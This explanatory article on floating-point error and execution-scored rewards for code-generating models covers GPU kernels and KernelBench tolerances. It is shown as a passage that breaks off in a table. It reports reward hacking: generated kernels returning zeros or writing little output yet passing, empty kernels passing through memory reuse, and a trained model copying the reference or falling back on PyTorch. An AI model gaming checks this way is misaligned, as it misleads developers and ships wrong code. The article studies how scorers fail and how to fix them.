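# Numerical-precision loopholes in code-generation rewards scored by execution

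## How programs are rewarded for numerical output, and what a floating-point number is

Developers train many code-writing language models by running the programs the models write and scoring them. Training adjusts the model to raise this score, called an execution reward, which depends on the program's output, its speed or both. For some tasks, such as sorting a list, the output can be checked exactly. Exact checks rarely work for programs that compute with real numbers, because computers keep only a limited number of digits, and two correct programs for the same formula often disagree in the last few.

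The scorer (the whole program that runs a candidate program and returns its reward) usually has to accept answers that are only close to a trusted one. A wrong program whose output falls within the allowed margin earns the same reward as a correct one. Loose margins are the simplest numerical-precision loophole. Others come from formulas that fail only on untested inputs, arithmetic in a shorter number format than the task requires, overflow, and constraints that a solution may break slightly and still count as feasible.

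Much of the evidence concerns GPU kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processor. Kernel writing is an obvious target for automated training because fast kernels save a great deal of money in AI work, few people can write them, and a machine can check whether a kernel's output looks right and measure how long it took.

### The training loop

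Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained the open model QwQ-32B to write kernels in CUDA, the programming language for NVIDIA's GPUs. In the simpler version of their setup, each training step gives the model a task in the form of a reference: a short, trusted program in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. The model writes 16 responses. The scorer compiles each candidate, runs it on random inputs, compares its output with the reference's output and, if they agree, times it. The score is

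S = 0.3 · correct + (reference time / candidate time) · correct,

where "correct" is 1 if the candidate passed the check and 0 if it failed. A correct kernel that runs twice as fast as the reference scores 2.3, a correct one at half the reference's speed scores 0.8, and a wrong one scores nothing. The training algorithm then compares the 16 scores with one another and adjusts the model's weights, so that responses like the high scorers become more likely and responses like the low scorers less likely. In the full version the model also revises each kernel over four turns, reading error messages and timings as it goes, and each turn earns a discounted share of the scores that follow it. On 100 tasks outside the training set, the share with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, as measured by the authors' own checks.

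Correctness multiplies both terms of the formula, so a kernel that fails the check gets no reward. Among kernels that pass, the reward depends only on speed and has no upper limit. Skipping part of a computation is one of the easiest ways to be fast, so if the check wrongly accepts a kernel that skips work, that kernel will often get a higher reward than one that does the full computation.

Evolutionary program search uses the same kind of scorer but does not change the model's weights. A controlling program keeps a pool of candidates, prompts a model to modify the better ones, runs the results and keeps those that score well. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes such a system, which optimised kernels with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used off the shelf. A fault in the scorer can distort a search as badly as a training run, but the damage from a search stays in the pool of programs, while training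 puts it in the weights, where it can carry over to new tasks.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two with a fixed number of digits. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, writes it as

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − offset) × 1.significand.

One bit of a floating-point number holds the sign. The exponent bits set the scale, and the number of them determines how large or small a value the format can represent. The significand bits hold the digits after the leading 1, which isn't stored because every normal binary number begins with it.

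The 16-bit format fp16, which has five exponent bits and ten stored significand bits, cannot represent 0.1 exactly. In binary scientific notation, 0.1 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁴. The ten significand bits store the fraction 0.6 in steps of 1/1024, and the nearest step is 614/1024, or about 0.5996. The closest fp16 value to 0.1 is therefore about 0.09997559.

This replacement of a real number by its nearest neighbour in the format is rounding, and its error has a simple bound. Mary (2025), in *Approximate computing in numerical linear algebra*, states it as

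fl(x) = x(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where fl(x) is the rounded value and u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that rounding to the format can cause. In base two u equals 2⁻ᵗ, where t counts the significand bits including the unstored 1. For fp16 that gives 2⁻¹¹, about 0.00049, and the error made in storing 0.1 is roughly half of it. The standard model of floating-point arithmetic applies the same bound to each single addition, subtraction, multiplication and division: the machine returns the exact result with a relative error of at most u.

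The bound covers only one operation. Longer computations accumulate errors, and the total error depends on the order of the steps. Between 2048 and 4096, neighbouring fp16 numbers are 2 apart, so the format has no 2049. Adding 1 to 2048 therefore gives 2048, as does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then 2048 gives 2050, the exact answer. A reader of the code would not call either order a bug. GPU kernels routinely reorder sums, because thousands of threads each add up a portion and then combine the results.

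Some bit patterns stand for something other than a normal number. *A Novel Approach to Generate Correctly Rounded Math Libraries* (2020) sets out the encoding:

- If the exponent bits are all zero, the leading digit becomes 0 instead of 1. These numbers are subnormals (zero is the case where the significand is zero too). They fill the space between zero and the smallest normal number, but with fewer and fewer significant digits. In fp16 the smallest normal number is about 0.000061, and the spacing below it is a constant 0.00000006. Storing 10⁻⁷ in fp16 yields about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, an error of 19%. The bound u does not hold there.
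- If the exponent bits are all one and the significand is zero, the pattern means plus or minus infinity. A result too large for the format overflows to infinity. The largest finite fp16 number is 65,504, so 70,000 becomes infinity.
- If the exponent bits are all one and the significand is anything else, the pattern is a NaN, "not a number". Undefined operations such as 0/0 or infinity minus infinity produce it, and comparisons involving it follow rules of their own.

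Most computation on GPUs uses five formats. The figures for four of them agree with *Avoiding breakdown in incomplete factorizations in low precision arithmetic* (2024), and the figures for TF32 follow from its bit layout.

| Format | Total bits | Stored significand bits | Largest finite value | Unit roundoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 64 | 52 | 1.80 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| fp32 | 32 | 23 | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ |
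| TF32 | 19 | 10 | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ |
| bf16 | 16 | 7 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 3.91 × 10⁻³ |
| fp16 | 16 | 10 | 65,504 | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ |

The two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, balance range and precision differently. bf16 has the same eight exponent bits as fp32, so it covers almost the same range, but it has only about three significant decimal digits, compared with about four for fp16. According to Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, converting from fp32 to fp16 can easily overflow or underflow, a problem that converting to bf16 avoids.

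The 19 bits listed for TF32 in the table are its total width (one sign bit, eight exponent bits and ten significand bits), not the length of its significand. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the format as the fp16 significand joined to the fp32 exponent, taking 19 bits in arithmetic and 32 in storage. According to NVIDIA, which introduced it, TF32 is a mode of the GPU's matrix units and not a data type. The unit takes fp32 inputs, rounds them to TF32, multiplies them and adds up the products in fp32. The result is stored as an ordinary fp32 number, so a scorer that inspects only the output's data type cannot detect that each input lost 13 bits.

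### True value, reference value, candidate value

Every numerical check involves three quantities. The true value is what the mathematics defines. The reference's computed value is what the trusted program returns, including its rounding errors. The candidate's computed value is what the model's program returns. A typical scorer has access only to the two computed values.

The sum above shows how a scorer can penalize a correct answer. Suppose the reference adds 2048, 1 and 1 from left to right in fp16 and returns 2048, while a candidate adds the small numbers first and returns 2050. The candidate is exactly right and the reference is off by 2, but the scorer counts the difference as the candidate's error. A second candidate that adds in the reference's order would make the same error and match the reference's output perfectly. In general, the candidate's true error is at most the observed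 difference plus the reference's own error, and the scorer measures only the observed difference.

Numerical analysts measure the error in a computed value in two ways. Forward error is the distance between the computed value and the true one, in absolute or relative terms. If a program returns 3.16 for the square root of 10, the forward error is about 0.0023, or 0.072% of the true value. Backward error is how much the input would have to change for the returned answer to be exactly right. Since 3.16 is the exact square root of 9.9856, the backward error is 0.0144, or 0.144% of 10. Backward error is useful because inputs are usually uncertain by about a rounding error anyway. If an algorithm's backward error is that small, its answer may be exactly right for the true input.

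The condition number measures how strongly a relative change in the input affects the output. A teaching handout from the Max Planck Institute in Magdeburg gives it as |x|·|f′(x)| / |f(x)|. Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) gives the resulting rule of thumb that forward error is at most roughly the condition number times the backward error. The square root has a condition number of 1/2, so the 0.144% change in the input became a 0.072% change in the output.

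A large condition number means that a small relative error in the input can become a large one in the output. For example, f(x) = x − 1 has a condition number of 1001 at x = 1.001. Rounding 1.001 to fp16 gives 1.0009766, a relative change of only 0.0023%. Subtracting 1 is then exact, but the answer is 0.00097656 instead of 0.001, a forward error of 2.3%. The problem itself, rather than a flaw in the program, magnified the rounding error about a thousandfold. This complicates scoring by output comparison, which measures forward error. On a badly conditioned problem, two good programs can differ by more than a good and a bad program differ on a well-conditioned one.

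### The closeness test

The usual check compares each number a in one output with the matching number b in the other and requires

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|.

Here atol is the absolute tolerance, a fixed error that the check always allows, and rtol is the relative tolerance, which allows more error as the size of b grows. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) gives this as the rule behind PyTorch's allclose function, which passes an array only if every element passes.

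With both tolerances at 0.01, the pair b = 100 and a = 102 fails, because the difference is 2 and the allowance is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. The error is only 2%. The pair b = 0.002 and a = 0.006 passes, although a is three times b, because the difference is 0.004 and the allowance is 0.01 + 0.00002. When numbers are much smaller than atol, the relative term hardly contributes and the check stops distinguishing between them. With both tolerances at 0.0001, both pairs fail, but so does the correct sum from earlier. That sum, 2050, differs from its reference of 2048 by 2, and the allowance is now about 0.2, down from about 20 with tolerances of 0.01.

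Choosing a tolerance therefore involves a tradeoff between false accepts, which score wrong candidates as correct, and false rejects, which score correct candidates as wrong.

### KernelBench

Most of this research uses, attacks or repairs *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks in three levels. The levels contain 100 single operations such as a matrix product or a softmax, 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer would fuse into one kernel, and 50 complete network architectures. Each task supplies a PyTorch class named Model and a function that generates random inputs. The language model has to return a class named ModelNew that computes the same thing faster. One task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, so every output entry is a sum of 131,072 products.

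The scorer generates five sets of random inputs, all in the single shape the task specifies, and runs both programs on each. If the outputs pass the closeness test, it runs each program a few times to warm up, times 100 more runs, and divides the reference's mean time by the candidate's. The headline metric, fast_p, is the fraction of tasks on which the candidate is both correct and more than p times as fast as the reference. When p = 0, it is the fraction of kernels that are correct.

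Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on five random inputs and then on a hundred. Fifty passed every time, nineteen returned wrong values every time, and the rest had the wrong output shape, crashed or did not compile. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, which is decent evidence that five inputs work as well as a hundred from the same generator under the same tolerance. But a kernel that was wrong by less than the tolerance, or wrong only on a kind of input the generator never produces, would have counted among the fifty that passed.

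Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, later updated it in *KernelBench v0.1*. The update enlarged many tasks that had run in microseconds, too short to time properly, and repaired tasks whose outputs barely varied. It also added an option to draw inputs from other distributions, but standard normal numbers remained the default.

The absolute and relative tolerances, both initially 0.01, also changed. *The FM Agent* reports tightening them to 0.0001 for its own experiments to match the precision of fp16, but the unit roundoff of fp16 is nearly five times larger than that. For example, 1.0004 correctly rounds to 1 in fp16, but at 0.0001 the test would reject that result against an fp32 reference. KernelBench's later code avoids this by choosing the tolerance by format. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and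 Singhal, 2026) gives the tolerance as 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for fp16 and bf16, and *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) gives the same value for the 16-bit formats.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter re-evaluation of the benchmark, uses a tolerance of 0.001 rather than 0.0001 even for fp32, arguing that legitimate kernels which add up long sums in a different order from PyTorch can have errors close to 0.0001. A claim that a kernel is "correct on KernelBench" therefore means little without the version, the number format and the tolerance.

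KernelBench began as a test for comparing models, where loose scoring inflates the reported results. According to *Measuring the Checker* (2026), KernelBench-style verdicts are now also used to select which generated kernels go on to production experiments, and as the reward in reinforcement learning. Baronio and colleagues trained on 180 KernelBench tasks.

### Bugs and exploits

A wrong program can pass a check by accident or by design. An innocent bug is a failed attempt at the task that happens to pass, while a deliberate exploit is written to pass without doing the task.

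Agarwal and colleagues found an example while evaluating prompted models, without any training. The task was softmax, which turns each row of a matrix into positive numbers that sum to 1. Each row had 393,216 entries. One generated kernel applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 entries, so its rows summed to 384. The correct entries are far below the absolute tolerance, and the wrong ones were still small enough to pass, so the kernel scored a speedup of 1.741. The researchers thought it was their best result for two days, and they now call it an exploit. We can't tell from the code or the score whether it was an exploit or an ordinary mistake, because a competent programmer would also start by splitting each row into chunks and could forget to combine them at the end.

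Baronio and colleagues describe a fault in KernelBench's scorer. The scorer ran the reference first and then the candidate, whose output could be placed in the same memory while it still held the reference's answer. A kernel that computed only part of its output would then pass, because the rest was already correct. A programmer who got an index wrong would benefit from this without knowing it. An empty kernel would also pass, and Scaling Intelligence Lab lists kernels that do nothing and pass because of memory reuse among the common forms of reward hacking. Baronio and colleagues fixed the fault by running the candidate first.

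Other cases look more deliberate. When Baronio and colleagues trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it often copied the reference or wrapped its own broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. The copying is hard to interpret as an attempt to write a new kernel, but the fallback is more ambiguous because careful engineers write fallbacks too.

The score formula above depends only on whether the outputs matched and how long the program took. An accident and a trick with the same output and running time therefore receive the same reward, and the update makes both more likely in the same way. If all the honest attempts at a hard task fail, the faulty ones may be the only responses that earn any reward, and Baronio and colleagues observe that training then reinforces them disproportionately. A mistake the model first made by chance can thus become habitual without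 any intent to exploit the reward.

Reward hacking, in the broad sense, therefore means gaining reward through a fault in the scorer instead of doing the intended task, whether the program contains an accidental bug or a deliberate exploit. Intent still matters for judging what a model is disposed to do, but that judgement requires other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or its behaviour once the fault is fixed. Intent matters much less for repairing the scorer, because the same repair removes the reward for both the bug and the exploit.

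## Tolerances wide enough to accept a wrong answer

The formula for softmax on a row of d numbers is

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(x_d)).

KernelBench's softmax task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 entries each. The outputs in each row sum to 1, so their average is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.718 with a mean of 1.718, which puts every output between about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.0 × 10⁻⁶.

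Suppose a candidate skips the computation and returns a tensor (an array of numbers) of zeros. Its error at each position equals the size of the correct output, which is at most about 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. The zeros pass at both settings, because the 16-bit tolerance of 0.01 is about 2,500 times that maximum and the fp32 tolerance of 0.0001 is about 25 times. The relative term makes no practical difference, because it is a small fraction of a tiny output. *Measuring the Checker* also reports that an all-zeros kernel passes every official trial of this task.

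Longer rows make the problem worse. With inputs between 0 and 1, the largest softmax output in a row of d entries is roughly 1.58/d, so an output of all zeros starts to pass at a tolerance of 0.01 once a row has about 160 entries, and at 0.0001 once it has about 16,000. *Measuring the Checker* reports that the largest relative error that passed the 0.01 check was 39% for rows of 64 entries and 2,500 times the correct value for rows of 393,216.

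Drawing more random inputs of the same kind or rescaling them doesn't help. *KernelBench-Verified* also tests kernels on inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, with a tolerance of 0.001 for fp32. Tripling the inputs raises the largest softmax output to about 8 × 10⁻⁶, so a kernel that returns all zeros would still pass. An input that concentrates the softmax output in one entry works much better. If one entry in a row is 20 and the rest stay between 0 and 1, that entry's output is above 0.99, and a zero in its place fails at any of these tolerances.

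### Two generated kernels

Agarwal and colleagues found this fault in kernels written by prompted models. Their study covers 879 evaluations in bf16 on the first 60 level-1 tasks of KernelBench. A tensor of zeros passes four of the 60 tasks at the bf16 tolerance and two at the fp32 tolerance.

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 0.01 (bf16) | Zeros pass at 0.0001 (fp32) |
|---|---|---|---|
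| Softmax | 4.02 × 10⁻⁶ | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 3.98 × 10⁻⁵ | yes | yes |
| Minimum along one dimension | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | yes | no |
| L2 norm | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | yes | no |

All four operations produce small numbers from large inputs. The two norm tasks divide many entries by their combined size, which grows with the number of entries. The minimum of a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 is nearly always close to 0. Agarwal and colleagues left the four tasks out of their reported success rates.

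Two generated softmax kernels had passed before the researchers noticed. One is the chunked kernel described earlier, which scored a speedup of 1.741. Its rows summed to 384, but its outputs averaged only about 0.001, a tenth of the bf16 tolerance. It would have failed at the fp32 tolerance.

The other kernel scored 283 times the reference's speed after writing only 0.3% of its output buffer, the memory set aside for the result. Its rows summed to 0.0026. These figures are consistent with an output that is roughly right in the few places the kernel wrote and near zero everywhere else. Such an output would also pass at a tolerance of 0.0001, so tightening to that fp32 setting would have removed the 1.741 result but kept the 283 result.

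Agarwal and colleagues investigated the second kernel only because its speed was physically impossible. A softmax has to read all 1.6 billion inputs and write as many outputs, and the GPU's memory speed limits how fast any program can do that. A speedup of 1.741 is believable, which probably helped the chunked kernel go unnoticed at first. KernelBench's check for cheating, which scans the code for library calls, flagged neither kernel because neither called a library.

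The models wrote these kernels at a sampling temperature of 0.8 and were not trained on the scores. Ranking the kernels by speedup was enough to put a wrong one first. Training would add a strong incentive to produce such kernels. Under the formula in *Kevin*, the 283× kernel would earn a reward of 283.3, while a correct kernel with the study's median verified speedup of 1.235 would earn about 1.5.

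In a similar case, an agent from the company Wafer wrote a single kernel for a matrix product, dropout and softmax on an AMD GPU. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the kernel requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory, 256 more than the hardware has. The driver software let it run anyway, and it returned garbage in 0.02 milliseconds, for a reported speedup of 104 times. The output passed with both tolerances at 0.001 because softmax spreads a total of 1 over 16,384 classes, so the correct values are only about 0.00006.

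Wafer became suspicious of the kernel's speed and retested it by hand with its existing defences, and the kernel passed again. It would not run at all on a newer version of the driver software. The excess of 256 bytes looks like a miscalculation, and the agent had written out the whole computation in its code. Under this tolerance, the failed attempt earned about as much reward as an empty one would have.

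### Benchmarks with small outputs

*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dropped every KernelBench task whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. This filter and several others removed 45 of 250 tasks. METR said that floating-point errors would probably dominate such small outputs. For fp32, the problem is more that the tolerance is too wide to check them. The outputs themselves are accurate enough, since fp32 stores 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ with about the same relative accuracy as 2.5.

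In *KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab acknowledged METR's finding and repaired many tasks, including some where an extra multiplication had pushed the outputs close to zero. The same release also used larger tensors, which counteracted this repair for softmax because longer rows have smaller outputs. The four tasks that Agarwal and colleagues list show that the repair was incomplete.

Even people who know about this mistake can easily make it. Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, DLRM-Bench, with 12 tasks from recommender systems. In their first draft, the largest correct output of one task was 0.0125, barely above the bf16 tolerance. They describe this as the same defect, although a tensor of zeros would have narrowly failed. Outputs at a quarter of their correct size would have passed. After they changed how the task's tables were initialized, the largest output of every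 task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

Lowering the absolute tolerance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. PyTorch's *torch.allclose* defaults to 10⁻⁸, far below anything KernelBench uses, but in one example from its documentation it still accepts 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ as close, although the first is ten times the second. Agarwal and colleagues instead divide the error by the size of the whole output, so the task's scale cancels out, and also check that softmax rows sum to 1.

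*KernelBench-Verified* excludes three level-2 tasks whose correct output is 0 for every input. One of them replaces all positive numbers with 0 and then all negative numbers with 0. A program that just returns zeros can score a speedup of 30x to 200x on these tasks. Because that program is correct, changing the tolerance would not help, and the only fix is to drop or rewrite the task.

### Large outputs and the relative term

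When outputs are large, the relative term can hide a large absolute error. In the matrix product from the previous section, each output is a sum of 131,072 products. If the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a product averages 0.25 and the sum is about 32,768. A relative tolerance of 0.01 then allows an error of about 328. A kernel whose loop stops 1,024 products early loses about 256 from each sum and passes.

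With both tolerances at 0.0001, the allowance shrinks to about 3.3 and that kernel fails. An off-by-one error that drops only the last product still passes every time, because no product exceeds 1. The resulting error is a few thousandths of a percent on these inputs, but the same kernel would lose nearly the whole answer on an input where the last product is the only large one.

*Measuring the Checker* planted small errors in correct kernels and kept those that at least one valid input could expose. KernelBench's own inputs, with the relative and absolute tolerances both at 0.01, missed 77 of the 384 errors that ended a loop one step early. The count doesn't show how many misses were due to the relative tolerance, the absolute tolerance, or inputs too easy to expose the error.

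A relative tolerance can also hide a constant error when the outputs are large in magnitude. Log-softmax returns the logarithm of each softmax output. For rows like those in the softmax task, the correct values lie between about −13.4 and −12.4, so a kernel that returns zeros is off by more than 12 and fails. *Measuring the Checker* counted 28 planted faults that the tolerance hid in softmax and only 9 in log-softmax. But a relative tolerance of 0.01 on numbers of this size still allows an error of more than 0.13. A kernel that adds 0.13 to every correct value passes, even though the probabilities it represents are all 14% too large and each row sums to 1.14 instead of 1.

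### Which output sets the allowance

The closeness test isn't symmetric because its relative term, rtol · |b|, depends only on the output passed as the second argument, according to PyTorch's documentation. The KernelBench code that Agarwal and colleagues quote passes the reference's output first and the candidate's second, so the relative allowance grows with the magnitude of the candidate's output. *KernelBench-Verified* passes the two outputs in the opposite order.

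At KernelBench's tolerances, the order of the arguments makes a negligible difference. Suppose the reference returns 100 and both tolerances are 0.01. The test accepts candidates from 98.99 to 101.01 with the reference second, and from 99.00 to 101.02 with the candidate second. For a candidate that returns 0, KernelBench's order, which puts the candidate second, is slightly stricter because the relative term is zero.

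Argument order matters when the relative tolerance is large. With both tolerances at 0.5 and a reference value of 100, the accepted range is 49.5 to 150.5 if the reference comes second and about 66.3 to 201 if the candidate does. At a relative tolerance of 1, a test with the candidate second has no upper limit, because the allowed error grows with the candidate's value. Putting the reference second avoids this and has no drawback.

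### Nine planted bugs

For *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Dipankar Sarkar of Arizona State University assembled 24 small programs, 15 correct and 9 with a planted bug. The bugs imitate mistakes that models make when copying a formula. One doubles every output of GELU, a function that neural networks apply to each number separately, by leaving out the factor of 0.5 in its formula. Others omit a square root or overwrite a running sum instead of adding to it.

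All nine buggy programs passed the usual kind of check, which uses one fixed input shape. Sarkar then tested every program on 30 random cases in each of fp32 and fp16. The cases varied the input shape and included awkward sizes such as 3, 7 and 1,025. The reference computed each answer in fp64 on a CPU and rounded it to the format under test, and each operation had its own absolute tolerance. This check caught all nine bugs and passed all 15 correct programs. After Sarkar added a correct and a buggy version of one more operation, the pass or fail results were identical on five types of GPU.

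Different parts of the new check expose different bugs. The doubled GELU failed 29 of 30 cases in the reported results, so almost any shape reveals it if the tolerance is tight enough. A softmax bug failed only 13 of 30. That kernel processes each row in a block of fixed size and must fill any spare positions with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. The buggy version fills them with 0, whose exponential is 1, so each spare position adds 1 to the denominator. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, it returns 1/4 for each entry instead of 1/3. A row of 256 has no spare positions, so the bug has no effect there and no tolerance could detect it.

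Sarkar planted the bugs, so the study doesn't measure how often models make them. The nine passes also depend on how loose the fixed-shape check was. At an input of 1, the correct GELU output is 0.84 and the doubled one is 1.68, and Sarkar attributes such passes partly to an absolute tolerance larger than the error. KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 would reject this kernel on ordinary inputs. In *Measuring the Checker*, the official KernelBench check caught 91% of the planted arithmetic faults. Sarkar's result is good evidence that a fixed-shape check can accept gross errors, but it doesn't show that KernelBench accepts these nine.

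### How loose hand-picked tolerances are

In a follow-up study, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) measured how much tolerance correct kernels need. The study recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel and set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors. The hand-picked absolute tolerances were typically 100 to 200 times looser. The largest gap was for attention in fp16, where the hand-picked tolerance was 0.05 and the calibrated one was 0.000023, a factor of 2,184.

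The measured tolerances caught 82.4% of buggy runs, up from 73.2% with the old tolerances, but wrongly rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, whereas the old ones rejected none. The gain is modest for such a large tightening because some of the bugs were already easy to catch and others, like the softmax bug on a row of 256, leave the output correct on many shapes.

People who write kernels by hand choose loose tolerances too. *Beyond atol and rtol* describes a test in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, that set both tolerances to 0.5. The test passed a kernel even though a wrong memory offset corrupted its results. The tolerance wasn't the only cause, because the test also compared only a small part of the output, but the fix included tightening it to between 0.005 and 0.01. The Liger-Kernel library has a bf16 test with an absolute tolerance of 10,000.

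*Beyond atol and rtol* also examined the change histories of 11 kernel libraries and found that developers loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One likely reason is that a false reject stops someone's work until they deal with it, while a false accept goes unnoticed. Developers of a training scorer face the same temptation to loosen a tolerance whenever a kernel they believe to be correct fails.

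Those complaints are often justified. PyTorch's default test tolerances, which are much tighter than 0.01 for fp32, rejected 24% of correct runs of Liger-Kernel's kernels in the same study. For one bf16 kernel, which computes gradients for a normalisation step, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on rows whose values were nearly all zero. A tolerance wide enough for those rows is 20 times wider than the ordinary inputs require.

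## Unstable formulas that pass because the test inputs are easy

A candidate program can meet a tight tolerance on every test and still be badly wrong on other valid inputs. For example, the polynomial 9x⁴ − y⁴ + 2y² equals 65/81 at x = 1/3 and y = 2/3, and an fp64 program computes this almost exactly, so a scorer that tested only this point would accept the program. At x = 10,864 and y = 18,817 the polynomial equals 1, but the same program can get every digit wrong because the first two terms are each about 1.25 × 10¹⁷, where neighbouring fp64 numbers are 16 apart. *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (2026) uses these two points to calibrate a tool that looks for unstable formulas.

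The formula is algebraically correct at both points. Rearranged as (3x² − y² + 1)(3x² + y² − 1) + 1, the polynomial gives exactly 1 at the second point, because every intermediate value is a whole number that fp64 can store. Numerical analysts call a formula unstable when it produces much more error than a better arrangement of the same calculation would.

### Cancellation

Unstable formulas lose accuracy when they subtract two nearly equal numbers that already contain rounding errors. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) gives an example using b² − 4ac from the quadratic formula, in three-digit decimal arithmetic. With b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28, b² is 11.1556, which rounds to 11.2, and 4ac is 11.1264, which rounds to 11.1. The computed difference is 0.1 instead of 0.0292.

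The subtraction is exact here, since 11.2 − 11.1 is 0.1. But it cancels the leading digits, which were right, and leaves the last ones, which were mostly rounding error. Goldberg calls this catastrophic cancellation. Subtraction is harmless when neither number already contains rounding error, so the usual fix is to subtract before multiplying. For example, (x − y)(x + y) is safer than x² − y².

### Adding many numbers

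Sums accumulate error more gradually. When a program adds n numbers one after another, the first number passes through nearly every addition and picks up a rounding error each time. Goldberg's bound on the total error is roughly

n · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the unit roundoff. If all the numbers are positive, the relative error is therefore at most about n · u. For KernelBench's sums of 131,072 products in fp32, that is 0.8%.

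Real errors are usually far smaller, because some roundings go up and others go down. An old rule of thumb replaces n with its square root, which gives about 0.002% for the same sum. Higham and Mary (2019) proved a version of this rule in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*. If rounding errors are independent and average zero, the combined relative error of n operations stays below about λ√n · u with probability at least roughly 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2), which is 99.9% for λ = 4. Rounding errors aren't random, but Higham and Mary quote the numerical analyst William Kahan's view that a random model can still be useful. In one of their experiments, which multiplied and summed random numbers between 0 and 1 in fp32, the error stayed below the bound for λ = 1 in nearly every run.

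They also found two cases where the square-root rule fails. In very long fp32 sums of positive numbers, the error began to grow faster than the rule predicts after about a million terms. By then the running total is so large that many additions leave it unchanged, as happened with 2048 + 1 in fp16, and these errors all go in the same direction. In fp16 this starts at around 10,000 terms. The rule also fails when every term is the same, because successive additions then repeat the same rounding error.

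The order of addition also affects the error. If we add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on, each number goes through only log₂ n additions. Higham showed that the worst-case error then grows with log₂ n instead of n, and *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding* (2026) extends this result to other kinds of rounding. For 131,072 terms, the bound falls from 0.8% to 0.0001%. GPU threads combine their partial sums similarly, so the faster method is often also more accurate.

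Kahan's own summation method is more accurate still, but it takes three extra operations per term. It records what each addition lost to rounding and adds that amount to the next term. In the fp16 sum of 2048, 1 and 1, it records the first 1 as lost, so it adds 2 in the next step and gets the correct total of 2050.

All these bounds are relative to the sum of the terms' magnitudes. If positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the same absolute error can be larger than the answer. A test that sums only positive inputs, as many KernelBench tasks do, never produces this cancellation.

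### The one-pass variance

Normalisation layers in neural networks, such as LayerNorm and GroupNorm, subtract the mean from a group of numbers and divide by their standard deviation. They need the variance, which has two algebraically equal formulas:

variance = E[(x − E[x])²] = E[x²] − E[x]²,

where E means the average over the group. The formula on the right needs only a sum and a sum of squares, so a program can compute both in one pass over the data. It also subtracts two numbers that may be nearly equal.

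Suppose the data have mean 10,000 and variance 1. The average of the squares is then 100,000,001, and the square of the average is 100,000,000. Neighbouring fp32 numbers are 8 apart at that size, so both round to 100,000,000 and the computed variance is 0. If earlier rounding has moved one of them to a neighbouring fp32 number, the computed variance is 8 or −8.

A normalisation kernel divides by the square root of the variance plus a small constant, usually 0.00001. If the true variance is 1, a computed variance of 0 makes the outputs about 316 times too large, a computed variance of 8 makes them about a third of the right size, and a computed variance of −8 produces NaNs. Chan, Golub and LeVeque (1983), in *Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance*, call a negative result "a blessing in disguise" because it at least alerts the programmer.

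The two-pass method first computes the mean, then reads the data again and averages the squared differences from the mean. Those differences are around 1 in this example, so their squares are small and no important digits cancel.

Welford's algorithm gets a similar benefit from a single pass. It keeps a running mean m and a running total S of squared deviations. When the k-th number x arrives, the program computes d = x − m, adds d/k to m, and then adds d · (x − m) to S using the updated m. The variance is S divided by the number of values. Several threads can each process a share of the data and merge their results. For two shares with n₁ and n₂ values, the merged total is

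S = S₁ + S₂ + (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · (m₁ − m₂)².

Chan and colleagues compared the methods using the condition number of the variance, κ = √(1 + mean²/variance). The error bound grows with κ² for the one-pass formula and with κ for merged partial results, though they conjectured the second bound from experiments. The table applies their bounds, without small constant factors, to 1,024 fp32 numbers added in pairs.

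| Method | Reads of the data | Relative error bound | Uniform between 0 and 1 (κ = 2) | Mean 10,000, variance 1 (κ ≈ 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass formula | 1 | κ²u log₂n | 0.0000024 | 60 |
| Merged partial results | 1 | κu log₂n | 0.0000012 | 0.006 |
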